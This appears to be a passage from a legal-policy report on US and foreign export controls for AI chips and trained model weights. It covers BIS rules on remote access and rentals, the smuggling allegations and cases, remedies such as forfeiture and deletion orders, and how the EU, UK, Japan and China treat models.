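The move also made the rule stricter. Before the move, the requirement applied only if the seller knew that the chip was destined for such a company. Under § 742.6, the seller is liable even if it did not know, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. General Prohibition 10 still depends on knowledge, so a seller's unknowing violation does not necessarily make the buyer's later use of the chips unlawful. But the buyer normally knows where its parent company is headquartered,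 and now that BIS has issued the guidance, the buyer would struggle to argue that it did not know a license was required.

#### The relief for existing data centers

Suppose a Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Johor bought 3,000 H200s in October 2025 from a seller without a license. On a plain reading of General Prohibition 10, the subsidiary would have had to stop using them once it read the guidance. BIS prevented this by adding that, until further notice, "bona fide" data center operators need not stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips because of the guidance.

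General Prohibition 10 lists all four of those activities, but Hogan Lovells reads the sentence as suggesting that they would not violate it. On that reading, the subsidiary can finish training its model and start offering it to customers. BIS did not mention selling, lending or moving chips, so selling them, even to a neighboring data center, could still be a violation.

The relief is not very secure. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. BIS also limited the relief to operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR", which is hard for a company to meet if its chips arrived without a required license. BIS most likely meant to exclude smugglers and shell companies, but an operator cannot be sure.

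BIS also did not forgive the original sale. It directed companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lower penalty. A company that does so may still have trouble buying more chips. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, having a Chinese headquarters or parent can be enough to rule out case-by-case review, so the application faces a presumption of denial even if the buyer is in another country.

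BIS attached no condition about models to the relief, so the Johor subsidiary can send its finished weights to its parent in Hangzhou. The company can keep them even if BIS later withdraws the relief and the subsidiary has to switch off the chips.

### Whether past rentals were already unlawful

The May 2026 relief concerned companies that had bought chips. In the November rule, BIS also commented on data centers that had rented chips to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made a series of "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave D:5 and Macau companies remote access to chips.

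A deployment from 2025 was unlawful only if it broke a rule that applied at the time, and § 744.24 did not yet exist. In the easy cases, an operator could have violated the catch-all controls by knowingly training a model for Chinese military intelligence, or committed a violation by lying to its supplier about who would receive the chips. Neither ground would make ordinary commercial rentals unlawful.

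BIS's best argument that chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant need a license probably rests on the word "for." Its May 2026 guidance described the license requirement as covering chips that are "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Malaysian operator signed a contract with one Chinese tenant and then bought 5,000 H200s to fulfill it, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant, regardless of who owned them. The older advisory opinions do not fully answer this, because they concerned the rental service and not the earlier sale of chips to the operator.

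There are several reasons to doubt that the requirement went so far. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US controls did not bar such rentals before the November rule. In May 2025 BIS told operators to look for weapons or military-intelligence uses, which would have been strange advice if any chips for a Chinese tenant already needed a license. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that a widely perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the bill pass the House. BIS's press release described the November rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, which suggests that the two had differed.

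The claim is therefore strongest for a data center built for a single Chinese customer, particularly if the customer paid for the chips in advance. It is weak for a general cloud company that bought chips first and found tenants later.

BIS's opinion in the introduction to a rule also cannot make past conduct unlawful. A court would ask what the regulations meant when the conduct occurred. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule if that reading would unfairly surprise the people who had to follow the rule. An operator that relied on BIS's published opinions would have a good case.

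Even if the assertions are wrong, an operator, its bank and the technicians who maintain its chips may find it harder to deny knowledge of a violation once they have read them. The assertions do not affect models that the operator's tenants have already trained and taken home.

### Three cases

Public cases involving unlawfully obtained chips range from anonymous allegations to guilty pleas.

DeepSeek is the best-known developer to face such allegations. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips and had access to large numbers of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 an official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, which it could not lawfully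 have bought for use in China. Officials did not publish evidence for either claim, and no court has ruled on them.

The allegations concern more than one model. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. If it bought the chips before BIS restricted them in late 2023, the license requirement did not make it unlawful to train on them. Proof that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells in 2026 would not show that it trained V3 unlawfully.

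According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, who worked for Megaspeed, helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts sales to China at more than $7 billion. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting a relationship with Alice Huang. That was not an admission that anyone had broken export rules, and none of these accounts reports a criminal charge against Megaspeed.

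Liability in the Megaspeed case depends on what happened to the chips. Moving them to China without a license would have been a violation, and anyone who knowingly trained a model on them there could have violated General Prohibition 10. If Megaspeed kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, the rentals were probably lawful at the time. The government's November rule applies to future conduct. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

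The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a Texas case to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In the wider investigation, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. It did not announce any action against models that buyers may have trained on the chips that reached them.

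### Remedies that could reach a model

General Prohibition 10 probably applies only to the chip, not to a model trained on it, so the government would need some other power to act against the model. It has used several powers that could almost serve this purpose, but apparently none against a model because it was trained on smuggled chips.

#### Entity List designation

BIS can put a developer on the Entity List if it has reason to believe that the developer is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS reminded foreign model developers that it does not have to prove a violation to do this.

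Adding a company to the Entity List mainly cuts off its future supplies and has little effect on its existing models. BIS added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that the company's research helped China modernize its military. Zhipu later released GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyze the 2026 attack on its systems.

A denial order is a harsher measure against a company that has violated the rules. It can bar others from many transactions with that company involving items subject to the EAR. This could restrict dealings in a closed model stored in the United States, but not the use of a published model.

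#### Forfeiture

Forfeiture lets the government take property connected with a crime, usually property used to commit it and property that came from the proceeds. The seizures in the Hao Global investigation show how this works for chips and money.

A prosecutor could also try to seize the weights through forfeiture, arguing that the developer derived them from smuggled chips. The government would first have to win a case involving the developer's own property, and a developer that bought the chips in good faith might have a defense. A court would also have to decide whether "derived from" covers a file that a machine calculated. The government would then need access to every copy, because seizing a server in Oregon does not remove the file from a server in Hangzhou. If a company's only copies were in the United States, forfeiture could still give the government ownership of the weights.

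#### Procurement and import bans

A government can refuse to buy or use a model for almost any reason, so a procurement ban is the easiest of these remedies to impose. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 over privacy and security concerns. An agency could write a similar rule for models trained on unlawfully obtained chips, but it would need a way to check a developer's account of its hardware. It could require vendors to certify which chips they used and penalize false statements.

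Import bans are poorly suited to downloaded software. The International Trade Commission can exclude foreign "articles" from the United States for unfair trade practices, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that this power covers only physical things, so a model file sent over the internet would fall outside it. Stan reports that in the November rule, the government also mentioned import restrictions as a possible penalty for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules. Such restrictions would pressure a government to police its data centers and would not depend on how anyone trained a particular model.

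#### Deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Under a 2022 settlement with the FTC, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete children's data it had collected unlawfully through a diet app, and any algorithms derived from that data.

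The FTC based these orders on deception, unfairness to consumers or violations of children's privacy law. Training on smuggled chips is none of these in itself. The FTC would have a better case if a developer had falsely told American customers that it obtained its chips lawfully. Even then, the FTC would have to explain why deletion was a suitable remedy and why a corrected statement or a refund was not enough.

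The case for deletion is also weaker for chips than for data. A model trained on someone's photos may retain information about that person, so keeping it in use can prolong the harm. But it retains nothing from the chips that trained it, and the same training on lawful H200s could have produced an equivalent model. The main argument for deletion would be deterrence, since a developer that can keep its model has less to lose from using smuggled chips.

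The Export Control Reform Act provides for fines, prison, forfeiture and the loss of export privileges, but it does not list deletion of a model as a penalty. BIS could still ask a developer to delete a model in a settlement. A developer with large American customers might agree, but one that sells only in China would have little reason to.

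## How other governments treat trained models

A French, British or Japanese company that trained a closed, general-purpose model in its own country on lawfully bought H200s would probably not need a license from its own government to send the weights to the hospital group in India. A Chinese company in the same position might need one, depending on what the model does and what data it was trained on. None of these governments appears to treat a model differently because of the chips used to train it, which the United States tried to do with § 734.9(l), its 2025 direct product rule for weights.

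| Where the company trains the model | Entry for model weights | Do the training chips matter? | What could still require a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | None | No | Weapons use, or some military uses in embargoed countries |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Weapons use, or use by military, police or security forces in embargoed countries |
| Japan | None | No | Weapons use |
| China | Draft entries for some large models | No | Training on sensitive data, or certain functions |

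### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The EU, Britain and Japan treat trained models similarly, largely because their control lists all draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agrees on common lists of military and dual-use items. The United States and every EU country except Cyprus belong to it, but China does not. The arrangement is not a treaty, so an agreed entry has no effect on a company until its own government writes it into law.

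The Wassenaar dual-use list has no entry for model weights. Its entry for "neural computers" covers machines whose hardware adjusts the connections between their parts, not files. The list defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, so weights fit its terms poorly, as they do those of the EAR. A government that wanted to control weights would do best to name them, as BIS did in 2025.

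General notes to the list exempt software and technology in the public domain, meaning that anyone may pass them on. A European company can therefore publish its weights without a license, much as an American company can.

Every member must agree before the group adds an entry. Russia is a member and has used its veto since 2022, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). Members still agree on some changes each year, but governments that want stricter controls on chips or quantum computers have begun adopting matching entries on their own. The EU puts items that the international groups have not formally agreed on in a separate "500 series", according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Several governments could list model weights in the same way without Russia's consent.

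### The European Union

Regulation 2021/821 requires a license, which the EU calls an authorization, to export anything listed in its Annex I. The requirement also covers listed items that pass through the EU or that an EU-based broker arranges to deliver elsewhere (European Commission, 2025).

Exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, or making it available there electronically. If weights count as software or technology, the French company exports them when it emails the file to India or gives the hospital group a download link. Sending them to Germany is not an export, and transfers within the EU require a license only for a short list of especially sensitive items.

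The EU's current Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. It adds chipmaking equipment, more integrated circuits and some information security libraries, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software vendor's summary that does not mention AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. Exporting such a chip from France now requires a license. But the EU has no foreign direct product rule, so listing a chip does not extend controls to what someone makes with it.

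The Commission can amend Annex I only in line with obligations and commitments that member states have accepted internationally, so it would need such a commitment before it could add model weights on its own. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) argued for keeping this power for another five years.

#### Article 4 and national rules

Article 4 is the EU's catch-all control, and it could cover the weights without any listing. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a license because an unlisted item may be intended for:

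- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- use as a part of military equipment that someone exported without permission.

An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authority and wait for it to decide. The Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium also require a license when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

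None of this affects a sale to a hospital. Article 4 might not cover a sale to a Chinese signals-intelligence institute either, for two reasons. First, the regulation defines military end use mainly as building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment, and using a model to sort intercepted messages is not clearly either. Second, the regulation refers to arms embargoes that the Council of the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the United Nations has formally adopted, and the EU's embargo on China may not count because it is a political declaration from 1989.

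A member state can fill such gaps with a national list. Under Article 10, other member states may then require a license for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). For example, France could list closed weights, and Germany could use the French entry to stop an export from Munich. National lists have mostly covered quantum computers and semiconductors, and no member state is known to have listed weights.

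The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation. Its public consultation, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, closed on 15 October 2026. The consultation's general description does not single out AI models.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept an older version of the EU regulation and its list. That list and a British one in the Export Control Order 2008 cover dual-use goods, software and technology, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK’s new consolidated dual-use open general export licence*. The British list has grown faster than the Wassenaar list in some fields. In 2024, for example, the government began requiring a license for all exports of certain chips that work at extremely low temperatures and are useful in quantum computing.

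The UK government's (2025) consolidated lists, published in December 2025, have no entry for model weights. A further update was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a blog's copy of the official notice. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade said in its October *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) that the update would cover chipmaking equipment, "advanced computing technologies" and specialized materials, but did not mention models.

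The British catch-all is better suited to controlling models than the EU's. Since 2022 the government has been able to require a license for any unlisted item that military, police or security forces in an embargoed country may use, without having to show that anyone will build the item into a weapon. It counts China as embargoed for this purpose. The government could therefore notify a London developer that it needs a license to sell weights to the Chinese signals-intelligence institute, whatever hardware the developer had used to train the model.

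Japan controls goods and technology under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and treats computer programs as a kind of technology. This avoids some of the difficulty US law has in deciding whether model weights are software or technology, though one could still argue that they are neither. Japan's control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's, with some additions, such as chipmaking equipment in 2023. They have no known entry for model weights.

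If the Japanese company from the earlier examples had trained its model in Osaka instead of Malaysia, it would have had to check whether the Indian buyer had any link to weapons programs. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry can also tell an exporter that it needs a license. Like the United States, Japan restricts some transfers at home. Since 2022, giving controlled technology to a resident under strong foreign influence, such as an employee on a foreign government's payroll, has counted as an export. But this rule matters only for technology that would need a license to be exported.

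### China and the TikTok algorithm

China's main rules for models are in its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which it has revised several times since 2001. The catalogue often describes technologies by what they do. No one may export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, a company must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations with the buyer, and then a license after signing a contract. Licensing a technology for use abroad counts as an export, even if the Chinese owner keeps the rights.

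In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while ByteDance was negotiating with American buyers, China's commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to the restricted part of the country's export control catalogue. These included technology for recommending personalized information based on data analysis, a fair description of the system that chooses what TikTok users see. The entry didn't name a company or set a computing threshold. ByteDance promised to comply, and the sale stalled.

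A buyer could still have bought TikTok's American staff, brand and user data without a license from Beijing, but TikTok would have been worth much less without its recommendation system. The entry therefore gave the Chinese government an effective veto over a sale between private companies, while leaving it free to approve a sale on terms it liked.

In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it and that ruled out continued cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. This made a compromise harder, because ByteDance had to stop running the algorithm to satisfy the United States but needed China's permission to hand it over.

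The United States and China announced a framework for a TikTok deal in September 2025. A Chinese official said it included licensing the app's algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law. When the deal closed in January 2026, a new American-controlled joint venture took responsibility for TikTok's US operations, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture. The venture committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data and keeping it in the cloud run by Oracle, a US company.

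Retraining may not remove the need for a Chinese license, because the venture must first receive something to retrain. The terms of the license are not public, so it is unclear whether Beijing claims any say over the retrained version. China based its claim on where ByteDance had developed the system and what the system did, not on the chips.

### China's 2026 draft on large models

China revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025, but the most visible additions were in other fields, such as gene editing and battery materials. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed a revision that would cover large AI models directly. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries have not yet put the new entries into force.

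The draft would control models according to the data used to train them. It would ban the export of large models that developers trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Chinese law reserves that term for data vital to national security, the economy or major public interests. Models trained on "important data", a broader category, would need an export license. A model's size would not affect how it is controlled, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. A small model trained on sensitive records could be banned from export, while a much larger one trained on public websites could be exported freely.

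This resembles the approach Khlaaf and colleagues proposed for the United States. It is as hard to check from the model file as a rule about chips, but it relates more directly to the danger, because a model can reveal some of its training data.

Other entries depend on what the technology does. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in a report for the state news agency Xinhua on the ministry's explanation. Agents above a certain performance level would need an export license, and the draft would ban the export of those made mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

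#### Deployment, access and publication

The commerce ministry also explained how the draft would apply to the main ways of selling a restricted model abroad:

- Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad is a technology export and needs a license.
- Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad can qualify for an automatic license, because the ministry sees less risk.
- Giving foreigners access through an API, an app or a website is not a technology export.
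- Putting a lightweight version on users' own devices is not one either, although a copy of the model then leaves China.

The treatment of hosted access matches BIS's older advisory opinions and differs from the US letter of 12 June 2026.

Published technology stays outside the Chinese controls, as it does under the EAR. But under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a license to publish a restricted model, whereas an American developer can post its weights without asking BIS. The ministry promises to grant these licenses automatically and almost immediately, so the burden is light for now, but it could later use the requirement to delay a release.

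#### Registration

The announcement already requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports that were under way on 16 October. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration covers transfers of ownership, licenses for use abroad and sales that put a foreign party in control of the technology's owner. Companies report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the price. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have registered and since released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian, an account that presents the official view and would be expected to report a smooth start.

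If the Hangzhou company trains its model in China on ordinary commercial data and the model has none of the listed functions, it probably needs no Chinese license to send the weights to the Indian hospital group. If the company used important data in training, it has to register now and would need a license once the draft takes effect. Both answers would be the same if it had trained the model entirely on Huawei chips.

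### Manus and the movement of AI companies abroad

In 2026 China also blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, an AI agent startup. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta acquired it that December, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). The reported price was $2 billion. Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its own agent software and engineers were a large part of what Meta was buying.

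China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's acquisition of Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). On 27 April, a different agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment. The ministry had at first seemed as though it might use the technology export rules instead. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the prohibition probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the investment rules.

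Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that Meta's deal for Manus was formally between an American buyer and a Singapore company. China's one-sentence order blocking the deal gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" instead of a specific company, which the law firm O'Melveny reads as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

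Staff are harder to control through a catalogue of technologies, but the Chinese government can restrict or discourage their travel. Manus executives reportedly could not leave China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid traveling to the United States.

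The October registration rule would make a similar case easier to catch. A startup that owns one of the listed agent technologies now has to register before a foreign buyer takes control of it, so the ministry would hear of the sale in advance. The rule is less helpful if the company has already moved its technology abroad. Beijing would then probably rely on investment review again.

### The objection to US reach

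Under international law, a state can usually regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere. US foreign direct product rules go further and can forbid a Malaysian company from selling a Taiwanese chip to a buyer in Thailand because the chip was made using American technology. Critics object that this lets the United States govern foreigners in their own countries, where the same sale may be legal.

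European governments made this objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by restricting equipment that European companies made with American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state cannot use them to claim authority over the people who hold them abroad. Britain ordered several companies to carry out their contracts, and a Dutch court ruled that the US measures did not excuse an American-owned company in the Netherlands from delivering. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

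A rule about model weights relies on an even weaker connection to American technology. A chip made in Taiwan is a fairly direct product of that technology, while weights that a Polish company trains on the chip reflect the company's own data and methods. The objection is much weaker against the June 2026 letters because the company and its models were American, although the letters harmed users in allied countries more than § 734.9(l) ever did.

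#### Replies in favor of the US rules

One reply is that foreign companies accept the conditions when they choose American technology. A buyer that signs a contract promising to follow the EAR has little ground for complaint. The EU also uses contracts to limit what happens abroad, requiring exporters of some goods to forbid their customers to resell them to Russia. But it is hard to argue that a company consented if it rented chips from someone else without signing such a promise, or bought them before BIS wrote the rule.

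Under the protective principle of international law, a state may also act against serious threats to its security from abroad. This is a reasonably good basis for controlling a model that could help an enemy build weapons, but a less convincing one for controlling every closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because most uses of those models are harmless.

The most practical reply to the legal objection is that the United States can refuse to sell more chips to a company or country that ignores its rules, without punishing anyone abroad. Any government can decide whom to trade with. BIS warned in its November 2026 rule that if governments tolerate evasion, it may downgrade their countries' status in the US export control system or put companies on the Entity List. This leverage makes the rules effective, but it does not answer the objection when BIS also seeks fines or prosecutions.

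China's criticism is harder to take at face value because China has adopted similar rules. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for some foreign-made products that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths or are made with Chinese rare earth technology, but it suspended the requirements the next month. In July 2026 it forbade foreigners to pass Chinese-origin dual-use items to 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). China described the ban as a response to EU sanctions on Chinese companies.

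### Blocking measures

The EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies from complying with certain foreign laws. It also bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. But it applies only to the laws named in its annex, which are US sanctions on Cuba and Iran and do not include the EAR. If BIS had enforced its 2025 control on weights, the Polish company could not have relied on the statute unless the Commission had first added the US rule to the annex.

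Since 2023 the EU has also had the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It allows tariffs, limits on public contracts and other countermeasures when a foreign government uses trade or investment pressure to interfere with the policy choices of the EU or a member state. It would suit a threat such as cutting off chips to a country until it changed its AI policy, but would be much harder to apply to an ordinary US license requirement for an individual company.

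China's measures are broader. Under rules from 2021, the commerce ministry can order people in China not to comply with a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts their dealings with other countries. A Chinese company that is harmed because someone obeyed the foreign law can sue for compensation. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids helping carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and citizens. The ministry cited that law in its warning about the US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. A European cloud company that refuses a Chinese customer to keep its American chip supply could therefore face a lawsuit in China.

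Blocking measures cannot compel American suppliers to keep shipping chips. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so a government that orders its companies to defy BIS may leave them without hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool computing power with their neighbors.
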